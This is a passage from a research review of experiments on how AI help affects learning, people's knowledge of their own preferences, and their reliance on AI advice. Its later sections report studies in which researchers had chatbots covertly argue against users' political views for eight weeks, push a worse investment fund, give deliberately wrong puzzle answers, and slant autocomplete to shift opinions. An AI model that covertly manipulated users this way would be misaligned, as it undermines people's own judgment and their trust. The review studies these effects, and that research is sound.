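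A school trial in Turkey provides better evidence, because the researchers decided which students could get answers. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand high school students in the fall of 2023. In each of four 90-minute math sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students practiced it and then took an exam without help. Some classes practiced with a plain GPT-4 chatbot and others with only their books and notes. A third group used a tutor version that had been given the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints rather than answers.

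During practice, students with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than students who had only books and notes, and students with the tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, students who had practiced with the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had only books and notes (about 27 points out of 100, compared with 32). Students who had used the tutor scored about the same as those with only books and notes.

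Bastani and colleagues think students did worse on the exam mainly because they used the plain chatbot as a "crutch". The students' most common message was "What is the answer?" The chatbot's mistakes could also have confused them, since it gave the right answer only about half the time, but they didn't do significantly worse on exam problems that matched the practice problems where it made more logical errors. More accurate chatbots may not solve the problem, since GPT-5 had the correct solutions in the fractions trials.

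Giving hints was not the only difference between the tutor version and the plain one, so the trial can't show how much of the tutor's advantage came from withholding answers. The tutor also more than doubled practice scores without raising exam scores, so Bjork's distinction between performance and learning applies even to carefully designed help.

### Programmers learning a new tool

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a code library for running several tasks at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two exercises, and half of them could use a chatbot that would write all the code if asked. On a quiz afterwards without AI, the chatbot group scored about 4 points lower out of 27. They also didn't finish the exercises significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes thinking about and writing their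 questions to the chatbot.

The gap was largest on questions about finding mistakes in code. People working without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which may have helped them learn. The AI company Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. General programming experience didn't keep people from learning less about a new tool when they used AI.

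Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people used the chatbot. The four who had it do all the work averaged 39% on the quiz, while the seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%. Two people who had the chatbot write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and people again chose their own approach. Still, the last two show that someone can get a complete answer early and do the thinking afterwards.

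Programmers now often use agents that write and test code with few instructions. Shen and Tamkin expect these agents to reduce learning more than the chatbot in their study did, because working out what to ask the chatbot took some thought.

### How much help, and how much thinking first

*The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn more when AI help reveals less of the answer. The 132 participants used clues to put six objects in order. They all solved puzzles alone for at least eight minutes, then for 20 minutes during which some could get help for a small penalty, and then alone again. The help came from a simulated AI that was always correct. It revealed the position of one object to some people and three to others.

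People who could see three positions did about as well afterwards as those who had no help. Those who could see only one did somewhat worse, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Wu and colleagues suggest that learning one position interrupted people's reasoning without making the puzzle much easier. Sometimes it only repeated a clue. This help gave people a small piece of the answer rather than helping them see what to do next, as a good tutor's hint does.

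People who asked for help on more than 40% of the puzzles later placed 4.15 objects correctly on average. People with similar starting scores who never asked placed 4.99 and were faster. People who asked less often did no worse than comparable people who never asked. Matching people on their starting scores makes these comparisons fairer, but heavy users may still have differed from the others in motivation.

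A follow-up, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), randomly varied the price of help among 124 people. People asked for help about twice as often when it was cheap, although the evidence for that difference was weak. After help was removed, all groups were equally accurate, but those who had had cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who never had access and 87 for those who had had expensive help. Because the researchers assigned the prices, this is better evidence that easy access affected later performance than a comparison of people who chose to ask more or less often would be.

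After Wu and colleagues accounted for initial ability, how often people asked for help didn't predict how much they improved. The share of time they spent working on a puzzle before asking did predict improvement, but only modestly. This is also a correlation, but it matters for assistants that answer without waiting for a request, because they take away time that someone using a chatbot could spend thinking before asking.

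### Trials in which AI improved learning

Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a review of earlier studies, warns that general-purpose chatbots without guardrails can harm critical thinking. But an ordinary chatbot can help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on that topic. About half could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool, and roughly two thirds of those did.

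Students who had been allowed to use AI got about 63% right on a test without it immediately afterwards, compared with 56% for the other students. A week later they were still ahead, by about 55% to 50%. Both groups also wrote a second essay without AI that week, and graders gave higher ratings for style and relevance to the students who had previously been allowed to use it. These students were more likely to break the rules on the first test, which could explain up to a third of their immediate gain. An AI detector found no difference between the two groups' second essays, so cheating is a less likely explanation for the higher essay ratings.

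Students with AI spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching for information. They had little else to do during the session with the time they saved. In ordinary life they might spend it with friends, so Contractor and Reyes don't conclude that widespread use of AI will raise learning overall.

AI help improved math learning in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a study of 274 people. Those who saw help written by ChatGPT gained 17%, compared with 1.85% for those with no help. The difference in gains between ChatGPT's help and human tutors' help wasn't statistically significant.

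Contractor and Reyes also describe trials in Nigeria and Sierra Leone in which students practiced with a chatbot under a teacher's guidance. Their test scores rose by 0.21 to 0.26 standard deviations. The Nigerian sessions took place after school, so extra teaching may account for some of the gain. In a trial by Fischer and colleagues, an AI tutor based on the course text raised exam scores by 0.34 standard deviations.

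Across 13 experiments, Contractor and Reyes calculated an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations on tests without AI. They included the Turkish school trial but not the trials by Liu and colleagues or Shen and Tamkin, and adding those would lower the average. The average is also a poor guide to the effect of any particular assistant, because the experiments range from plain chatbots to teacher-led lessons.

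The table compares the main trials. The tests differ, so the sizes are only roughly comparable.

| Trial | Help available | When people took the unaided test | Difference from people without AI, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, second fractions trial | Chatbot with the solutions | Immediately | −0.20 |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | Chatbot | Immediately | −0.42 |
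| Bastani and colleagues | Plain chatbot | Same session | −0.19 |
| Bastani and colleagues | Tutor that gave hints | Same session | −0.01 |
| Shen and Tamkin | Chatbot that could write all the code | Immediately | −0.74 |
| Contractor and Reyes | Any AI tool | Same session | +0.27 |
| Contractor and Reyes | Any AI tool | One week later | +0.27 |

### Why the results differ

The results probably differ partly because of what the chatbot replaced. The Turkish students were practicing something a teacher had just reviewed, and most people in the fractions trials already knew the basics. A chatbot could do their practice for them. The undergraduates knew very little about carbon capture or gene editing, so they had more to gain from an explanation.

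That can't be the whole explanation, because the programmers were also new to Trio. But they were told to finish as fast as they could, whereas the undergraduates earned lottery tickets for correct test answers. In the earlier experiment on copying pictures, people who relied heavily on the screen remembered much more if they expected a test. So people's goals may matter as much as the tool.

The evidence is mixed on whether hints are better for learning than answers. The Turkish trial's results favor the tutor that gave hints, but Contractor and Reyes found no clear harm even among students who had AI do the work for them. A week later, those students scored 0.19 standard deviations above the group without AI, compared with 0.29 for students who mainly used it to help them understand. Neither gain was statistically significant at the 5% level, and students chose how to use the tool. Contractor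 and Reyes also cite a study by Strömberg and colleagues in which AI raised homework scores but lowered exam scores. The exam losses were concentrated among students who finished their homework unusually fast and got high marks on it.

These trials provide little evidence about the timing of AI help. In the trials in the table, people could ask for help whenever they liked, so the comparisons don't show whether the same help would have done less harm, or more good, if it had come after they had tried the task themselves.

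Length of use doesn't clearly separate the good results from the bad either. Losses appeared after about ten minutes of fractions and in school sessions spread over a semester, while the undergraduates gained from 35 minutes of use. A 2026 meta-analysis, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, found no significant difference in results by length of use, AI platform or type of test. As with the meta-analyses of fading, that doesn't rule out that these factors matter. None of the trials in the table lasted long enough to test for the gradual loss of skill that some researchers suspect in doctors who use AI routinely.

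Most of the negative results come from tests taken within minutes of losing the chatbot, so some of the loss could be a brief reaction to working alone again. But Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* describes a chess study in which a gap remained weeks after training. Gains can last too, as the undergraduates' did for a week.

### What the trials leave out about preferences

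None of these trials measured whether people knew what they liked or valued. In some, participants judged how well they had done, which is a different kind of self-knowledge. In Turkey, students who had used the plain chatbot didn't realize that they had learned less, and those who had used the tutor wrongly believed they had done better on the exam. Among the undergraduates, those with access to AI learned more but didn't rate their knowledge any higher.

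Liu and colleagues suggest that people who don't work alone never find out what they are capable of, and that this may make them give up sooner, but they didn't test the idea. If it is right, AI help could also affect preferences indirectly, because someone who wrongly thinks she is bad at math may rule out a career she would have enjoyed.

Losing practice could also matter for tastes that require skill. A student who has AI write all her code may never become good enough to find out whether she likes programming. AI could have the opposite effect if it gets people through the unpleasant early stages. In Contractor and Reyes's study, undergraduates who could use AI rated their enjoyment of the task about 0.7 points higher on a ten-point scale. But the study didn't examine whether greater enjoyment led anyone to take up a subject, or whether the students still enjoyed the task without AI.

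One of their essay questions did ask for something like a personal judgment. Students had to decide which of three barriers to wider use of carbon capture was the most critical, and defend their choice. Graders scored the essays for accuracy, evidence, relevance, organization and style, but not for whether students had made that choice themselves. A week later the students wrote about a different question, so the essays can't show whether they still held their first view.

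## Experiments in which an algorithm selects or chooses for people

Nobody appears to have published a study of how well people know their own preferences after an assistant has chosen for them over weeks or months. In the closest experiments, an algorithm recommended films, steered what people looked at, or picked things for them, and researchers measured people's choices, beliefs, or ability to describe what they wanted.

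### What people learn from a recommended film

*The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2022) reports a six-month experiment with 1,006 users of MovieLens, the film site whose ratings Rafieian and Zuo used for their simulated viewers. For each user, Aridor and colleagues randomly split the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings into three equal sets. The site could recommend films from only one set. It also surveyed users about films from that set and one other, showing them each film's title and poster and asking what rating they expected to give it and how sure they were.

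Users watched about 3% of the films in the recommendable set, compared with 1.4% of those that appeared only in surveys and 1.2% of the rest, so recommendations did more than remind people that a film existed. When users were unsure about a film, a recommendation made them more certain and moved their expected rating toward the site's prediction. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2026), a later version of the paper, also reports that this influence was strongest among less experienced consumers.

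The rating a user expects to give a film depends on both the film and her taste. If she raises her estimate because the site predicts four stars, she may have learned nothing about her taste. If she has learned something general about her taste, she should also be surer about similar films. Aridor and colleagues found that users became surer about similar films after watching one, but not after only getting a recommendation. This evidence is only suggestive, partly because users chose what to watch. If the pattern holds, the newcomer can learn about her tastes by eating the dinners her assistant books.

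However, people were also more likely to watch films they felt sure about, so watching one recommended film could lead them to watch others like it. This might narrow their experience even if the site kept suggesting a wide range of films.

The surveys also asked regular users of a recommender to predict how they would rate films. On average, their predictions matched the ratings they gave after watching, and their errors were larger when they had said they were unsure. This is mildly reassuring, but all of them had already rated more than 100 films, and people who do that may think about their tastes more than most. The researchers could check predictions only for films that users went on to watch, and they had no comparison group without a recommender. Turning recommendations off for a random half of new users and later giving everyone the same survey would come much closer to testing whether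 a recommender affects self-knowledge.

### Narrow experience and overconfidence

*Beyond the Stars* (Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto, 2025) found that showing people ratings led to better purchases when everyone agreed which product was best, but not when tastes varied. Algorithmic recommendations, which can differ from person to person, did help when tastes varied. However, an algorithm that tailors what people see may give them a misleading picture of what they don't see.

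Bahg and colleagues tested this by having people learn eight categories of fictional aliens, which nobody knew anything about beforehand. Each alien had six features, such as brightness and curvature, hidden behind gray boxes until someone clicked on them. Over 128 rounds, an algorithm modeled on YouTube's tracked which features a person tended to uncover. It predicted how many they would click on for each of 32 aliens and drew the next alien from the 12 with the highest predictions.

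The researchers recruited more than 340 people, but *Personalization algorithms create an illusion of competence, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the main analysis covered 200. The algorithm picked the aliens for 120 of those 200. A control group saw every category equally often and had to look at every feature. Another group chose which categories to study.

Of the 120 people who got personalized aliens, 109 never saw at least one of the eight categories. The group also looked at fewer features. When they later sorted new aliens, they made more mistakes than the control group, as would be expected given what they had missed. They could have given unfamiliar aliens a label they hadn't seen before, but they rarely did. More worryingly, they were often highly confident when they wrongly put these aliens into categories they knew. In a conference abstract, Bahg, Day and Galdo suggest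 that this could happen if people assume that what they haven't looked at resembles what they have.

The evidence that personalization distorted people's picture of the categories is moderately strong. Bahg and colleagues report Bayes factors, which measure how many times more likely the data are if there is a difference than if there is none. The factors ranged from about 4 to 30 on their main measure, which reflects which categories people confused, and from about 1.4 to 10 on accuracy. A test in which people judged whether two aliens belonged together was inconclusive. Personalization made no clear difference with another set of categories, which even the control group found hard.

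People who chose for themselves did about as well as the control group, for whom a computer had chosen. The harm therefore seems to have come from the lack of variety, as in the models of viewers who watch only one kind of film, rather than from not getting to choose.

This study tested judgment, since every alien had a correct category and participants didn't have to say which ones they liked. The newcomer might make a similar mistake about her tastes if her assistant booked only quiet, expensive restaurants, becoming confident that she dislikes lively ones without having been to any. But the MovieLens users, who had much more experience with films than anyone had with the aliens, were less sure when their predictions were worse.

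### What agents choose on someone's behalf

In the alien experiment, the algorithm only selected what people saw. *The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the choices language models made for people were more conventional or less varied than the people's own.

They measured distinctiveness by popularity. In their Facebook data, 12,353 people followed Eminem's page and only 69 followed Edith Piaf's, so choosing Piaf counted as more distinctive. One measure of diversity was how evenly someone's choices were spread across categories such as music and sports:

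H = −(Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ) / log₂ k

Here pᵢ is the share of choices in category i, and k is the number of categories. H is 0 if all choices fall in one category and 1 if they are spread evenly. The researchers also measured what they call psychological diversity, which is how much the pages differed in the typical personality of their followers.

The first study used the profiles of 1,000 Americans who had shared their Facebook data for research. GPT-4o chose one page from each of several pairs that a person already followed. It did this both as a generic agent with no information about the person and as a personalized agent that had their age, gender, ten other pages they followed and a summary of their status updates. Matz and colleagues compared both agents' picks with random picks from the same pairs.

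In the second study, 348 people each chose 10 to 15 items from a catalog of 150 films, books or podcasts. Agents running on GPT-5-mini picked the same number of items for each person, and the personalized agent had a summary of that person's ChatGPT history. This time, the researchers measured psychological diversity by how different the items were from one another.

The table shows how the agents' picks differed from the comparison, in standard deviations.

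| Agent | Comparison | Distinctiveness | Spread across categories | Psychological diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, Facebook pages | Random picks from pages the person followed | −0.21 | −0.21 | +0.12 |
| Personalized, Facebook pages | Random picks from pages the person followed | −0.08 | −0.31 | −0.09 |
| Generic, films, books and podcasts | The person's own choices | −2.20 | +0.29 | +0.29 |
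| Personalized, films, books and podcasts | The person's own choices | +0.74 | −0.02 | −0.18 |

The Facebook results are hard to interpret because they use random picks as the comparison. If people had chosen their favorite from each pair, their choices would probably also have been less varied than random ones. The second study is more informative because it includes people's own choices.

There, the generic agent picked items that were far more popular than the ones people chose for themselves, but it gave each person slightly more variety. The personalized agent picked items that were less popular than people's own choices. It narrowed each person's range slightly, and on only one of the two measures. So there is stronger evidence that personalization keeps people distinct from one another than that it narrows each person's choices.

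For someone still learning her tastes, the variety of her own experience matters more than whether it differs from her neighbors' experience. She might learn more from an agent that sends everyone to the same wide range of popular restaurants than from one that tailors its bookings to her, though she would miss any unpopular ones she might have loved.

Agents' picks were less distinctive and less diverse when the agents chose items one at a time rather than all at once, and when they relied on the person's earlier choices of the same kind of item. An assistant that books each dinner separately, based on previous dinners, would do both. With most personalized agents, people who made unusual or varied choices themselves were generally no more likely to get unusual or varied picks.

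People who kept the final choice were harder to influence. Some browsed a catalog in random order, while others browsed one that ChatGPT had sorted, either generically or for them personally. The order made almost no difference to how distinctive or varied their choices were. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 American adults and found that they often favored letting an agent do much of the work while they stayed involved or had the final say. People who worried that automation would make an activity less fulfilling wanted less automation.

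Matz and colleagues measured only what people and agents chose. Nobody had to watch the films an agent had picked, so the results can't show whether people would have enjoyed them or learned less about their own tastes.

### Telling an agent what one wants

People who delegate a choice to an agent can describe what they want or show the agent their past choices. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared these approaches with 267 people. Each person made 13 choices between gambles, wrote instructions for an AI agent while able to review those choices, and then made 13 new choices. One agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 predicted the new choices from the instructions, and another predicted them from the earlier choices. People could earn a bonus from gambles the agents picked for them, so they had a reason to write good instructions.

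The agent that had seen people's choices was right 74% of the time, compared with 71% for the one that had their instructions and 65% for one with no information about the person. Just two of the harder choices were as useful as the instructions. When Claude wrote a description of each person's preferences from their 13 choices, an agent using it was right 73% of the time. So these preferences could be described in words, but people struggled to do it themselves.

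Both agents were worse at predicting the choices of people who most often violated expected utility theory, and the agent with written instructions did especially badly. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people may have more complicated preferences, which they can act on but can't explain.

People also had to decide which agent should choose for them. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the more accurate one, which isn't significantly better than guessing. They greatly overestimated the difference between the agents. These results could reflect poor self-knowledge, but people also had to guess how Claude would interpret what they gave it. The average gap between the agents was less than half a question out of 13, so chance must often have determined which did better.

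These results are relevant to the last step of the argument about early help, in which a person has to choose alone or tell the assistant what to do. If an assistant has made all the newcomer's choices, it has no record of what she would choose, so she has to describe what she wants. Given the three-point gap, that might not be much of a disadvantage. If she also rates each dinner, the assistant can use her ratings, which Ellis and Huang didn't test.

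Their study comes closer than the others to measuring self-knowledge, because people described their own preferences and then made choices that could be checked against the description. But it took place in a single session, and nobody had spent time delegating choices beforehand, so it can't show whether delegation makes people worse at describing what they want.

### Agreeing with an agent's version of oneself

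In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) tried to improve a language model's descriptions of 12 people in the UK by letting them test and correct the descriptions. The subject was home energy, on which few people have settled views. The model wrote each description from a survey. In an interview, the person corrected the description, answered questions about three scenarios and compared their answers with those of an agent that used the description. If the answers differed too much, the description was revised and the agent tried again. Later, the person and the agent separately answered questions about five new scenarios.

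Ten of the 12 people strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. But when people and agents answered separately, some agents took the same side as their person in every scenario, while others almost never did. The agents never gave neutral answers, as people sometimes did, and they resembled one another much more than the people did. One scenario involved slowing down electric car charging when renewable power was scarce. Whenever a person and their agent disagreed about this, the agent supported the slowdown and the person opposed it, often because they might need the car urgently.

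Fell argues that helping to design an agent can make people trust it too much, because they see it corrected until it agrees with them, may feel some ownership of it, and readily accept general, flattering descriptions of themselves. This is plausible, but Fell had no comparison group of people who got an agent without helping to design it. Participants also rated their agents without seeing how the agents had answered the new questions.

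Sometimes the person moved toward the agent instead. One participant opposed automated control of appliances, but realized from the agent's answer that they really objected to control by a third party. The agent seems to have helped this participant understand their own view. Another participant wanted energy discounts for struggling households to depend on the time of day, partly to discourage people from watching television all day. The agent's answer mentioned that some households would find it hard to change when they use energy. The participant then said it had "very, very cleverly captured everything that I would want".

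That participant may have discovered a concern they already had, constructed a new preference, or liked the more compassionate answer. Fell measured what people answered and how well they thought the agent represented them, but these measures can't show which of these happened. The later survey can't show which answer was truly theirs either, because people's views on unfamiliar subjects often shift. A participant who had opposed energy discounts for struggling households in the interview gave a neutral answer to a related survey question. The agent, which Fell had updated to match the earlier view, was still opposed.

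## Experiments on AI advice and people's own judgment

Some of Fell's participants may have just adopted the AI's answer. This is easier to detect when the question has a right answer and the AI gets it wrong, a situation several researchers have deliberately set up.

### Giving up on "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers picked details that people rarely write about online so that their language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would make up answers, and its answers were almost always wrong.

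In the first experiment, people working alone declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 6%. When the experiment was repeated with prerecorded AI answers, the shares were 44% and 3%. In the other three experiments, half the participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining. The table shows the results as a share of the six questions.

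| AI advice | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request (812 people) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| On request (812 people) | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| On request, payment reminders (843 people) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| On request, payment reminders (843 people) | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Shown automatically (853 people) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
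| Shown automatically (853 people) | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

When no money was at stake, people with the AI got 9.2% of the questions right across these experiments, compared with 27.5% for people without it. People with the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have accepted the AI's wrong answer to a question they could have answered correctly on their own.

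They were also much more confident in the one experiment that measured confidence. When no money was at stake, confidence averaged 75.9 out of 100 with the AI and 29.6 without it. When money was at stake, the averages were 73.5 and 37.7. These averages include ratings people gave after declining to answer. Those ratings were probably low, but there were too few of them to explain most of the gap.

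Under the payment rule, answering makes sense only for someone who is more than 50% sure of the answer. By a rough calculation from the averages in the last row, people who saw the AI's answers lost about 39 cents over the six questions, while people without AI lost about 4 cents. Money made people more careful, as they asked the AI about 4.5 times with payment reminders rather than 5.3. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgment, not their ability to use it. That fits the improvement when money was at stake, but even then, people with AI got only about half to 60% as many questions right as people without it.

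### What wrong advice can show

When an assistant is usually right, people who accept its answers may have judged them well or not judged them at all. Experimenters can partly tell which by deliberately giving wrong advice, because people who check the answers against what they remember should reject more of the wrong ones than people who don't.

Marcoccia and colleagues also argue that participants can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, but the participants didn't know that the tool was unreliable. The researchers also tried three more advanced models, which often got all but the hardest question right. Someone used to such models could reasonably have trusted an answer about a film. The experiments show that people often fail to notice when a fluent answer is made up. How much this harms them in ordinary use depends on how often the assistant is wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues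 didn't test whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the assistant is usually right.

Being able to say "I don't know" may matter even more for preferences than for facts. If the newcomer has been to only one lively restaurant and a friend asks whether she likes them, the accurate answer is "I don't know yet," which gives her a reason to try another. If an assistant tells her she prefers quiet places, she may stop wondering. The film experiments make this plausible, but they tested only facts.

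### Cognitive surrender

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) defines "cognitive surrender" as adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. The paper distinguishes this from cognitive offloading, in which someone hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about it. Its three main experiments used seven puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

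In the first experiment, 359 people worked on the puzzles in a laboratory, and about two thirds of them could consult GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. People consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 93% of the time and wrong advice 80% of the time.

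The 80% figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because the wrong advice was the same mistake that many people make on their own. The share of puzzles people solved is a better measure. People without the chatbot solved 45.8%, while those with it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. People with the chatbot had an average confidence of 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for those without it, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

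If those figures held elsewhere, a chatbot would need to be right only about 36% of the time for people to solve more puzzles with it than without it. That is a strong reason to use one, but it does not show whether people get better at solving them.

A 30-second time limit lowered scores with and without the chatbot. In another experiment, Shaw and Nave paid half of 450 people for correct answers and told the same half after each puzzle whether they had been right. These people rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the rest. They still solved only 45.5% of the puzzles when the chatbot was set to be wrong, compared with 64.2% without it. Because the same people got both payment and feedback, the experiment can't show which mattered more. Feedback may explain why the improvement was larger than the one Marcoccia and colleagues got from small payments alone.

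Across the experiments, when people consulted a chatbot that was wrong, they gave its answer 73% of the time. Shaw and Nave classify these cases as surrender, but they infer this from the answers rather than from observing how people were thinking. Some people may have thought hard and found the chatbot's explanation convincing, or reached the same wrong answer before they opened the chat.

### Forming a view before seeing the AI's

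In one experiment, Marcoccia and colleagues displayed the AI's answer automatically. This is close to a test of an assistant that acts early, since nobody had to ask for the answer. The results were much like those when people had to ask. But when no money was at stake, people who could ask had done so for about 88% of the questions, so automatic display could change little. No group answered first and then saw the AI's answer.

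Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues made that comparison in a 2022 study of 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Some saw an AI's findings from the start, while others recorded a provisional reading first. Those who recorded their own reading first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Judging first didn't make them better at telling when the AI was right, and they may have just become attached to what they had written. They were also trained professionals, so the study doesn't show how a beginner would learn to read X-rays either way.

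The order in which people see advice and make their own estimate may help explain why other research finds that people take too little advice. *AI gives us access to plenty of advice*, from the University of Milano-Bicocca, describes two experiments in which 89 people received advice from seven artificial advisers and used it less than they should have. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people typically move only about a third of the way toward an adviser's view, when moving halfway would be more accurate. In many studies of this kind, people give their own estimate before they see the adviser's. They then have an estimate to defend, whereas people who see the advice first may never form one.

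A recommendation can also make people reluctant to act on what they already know. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a person choosing between a safe option and a risky one. If the risky option turns out badly, the person loses c₂. If they play safe when the risky option would have been good, they lose c₁. When an algorithm recommends the safe option, ignoring it and being wrong costs an extra Δ, in blame or regret. The person then takes the risk only if the probability of a bad outcome is at most

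c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + Δ)

Suppose the newcomer is deciding between the pizzeria and an unfamiliar restaurant, and c₁ and c₂ are both 1. On her own, she would try the new place if she thought the chance of a bad evening was at most 50%. If her assistant recommends the pizzeria and Δ is also 1, the limit falls to 33%. She explores less even if the recommendation told her nothing new, because being wrong would now feel worse.

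McLaughlin and Spiess show that an algorithm can sometimes improve decisions by giving no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain. Their model, meant for decisions such as bail and medical tests, covers a single choice and leaves out what the person would have learned from taking the risk.

### Opinions and moral choices

Researchers usually can't give people plainly wrong advice on questions of value, but they can give different people opposite advice and see whether their views move apart.

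In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that suggested text in favor of social media, and others used one that suggested text against it. The assistant's slant affected both what people wrote and the opinions they reported in a survey afterwards.

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues later ran two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about contested social issues while an AI assistant offered slanted autocomplete suggestions. Participants' attitudes moved toward the assistant's position, and did so more than when people only read similar suggestions as ordinary text. Most didn't notice the slant. Writing the words oneself may matter, much as Johansson's participants came to like faces after defending them as their own choice, even though they hadn't chosen them.

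In a 2023 study by Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl, 767 Americans read advice that ChatGPT had written for or against sacrificing one person to save five, then judged whether the sacrifice was right. The advice influenced their judgments even when they knew it came from a chatbot, yet 80% said they would have made the same judgment without it. People can therefore adopt someone else's moral conclusion without realizing it. But few people ever face this dilemma, and many participants may have had no settled view for the advice to change.

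People with firm views are probably harder to persuade. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), participants with less rigid political commitments seemed more responsive to a chatbot's arguments, while those with strong views often resisted or became more convinced of their original position. The paper raises the possibility that users mistake the chatbot's arguments for their own clarified views. But the two may not be clearly distinct for someone still forming a preference, because people also form values by adopting arguments they hear from friends and teachers.

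AI can also make people less sure of their views. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports conversations in which an AI tried either to strengthen or to weaken people's opinions on subjects such as housing and immigration. The AI weakened their confidence for up to 21 days but did not strengthen it. Arguing against people's opinions gave them a reason to doubt, whereas in the film experiments the AI raised confidence by supplying missing facts. Doubt could prompt people to think further, or just leave them with a weaker opinion.

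*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested whether chatbots could get people to sign real petitions, and found that the chatbots' effects on attitudes did not correlate with their effects on behavior. Studies that measure only attitudes may therefore not show whether people's choices have changed.

### Whether warnings help

Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some people about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift in attitudes. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which labeling policy messages as AI-generated did not change how persuasive they were.

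*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an experiment in which people chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was plainly better. A chatbot raised the share choosing the better fund by over 20 percentage points when it promoted that fund, and lowered it by almost 30 points when it promoted the worse one. Its influence was just as strong when it appeared to come from a bank with a disclosed conflict of interest.

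DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found a warning that did work. They had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic policy misconception they held. A short message that the chatbot was biased against their party reduced its persuasive effect by 28%, and people argued back more. Unlike a label that only identifies a message's author, this warning gave people a reason to expect the chatbot to mislead them. But the chatbot was correcting their mistakes, so the added suspicion also kept some of them from learning something true.

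### Eight weeks of covert argument

Most of these experiments lasted a single session. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third did the same, then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

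Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't make people sit through an argument in ordinary life.

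The effects of persuasive conversations also partly fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained after a month. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), a chatbot's effect on attitudes to immigration fell from 0.36 to 0.21 points on the survey's scale over five weeks. Human persuasion had about the same effect as the chatbot at both times. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI's persuasive power in studies hasn't translated into real-world persuasion.

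The eight-week result is good evidence against the idea that a slanted chatbot steadily changes its users' political opinions. It is less reassuring about an assistant that makes decisions. Economic policy may rarely have come up in participants' chats, so they may have seen few of the covert arguments, whereas the newcomer's assistant influences her dinner every evening. The participants also already had views, so the experiment tested whether the chatbot could influence them, not whether people with no view would fail to form one.

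### Borrowed answers and the ability to judge

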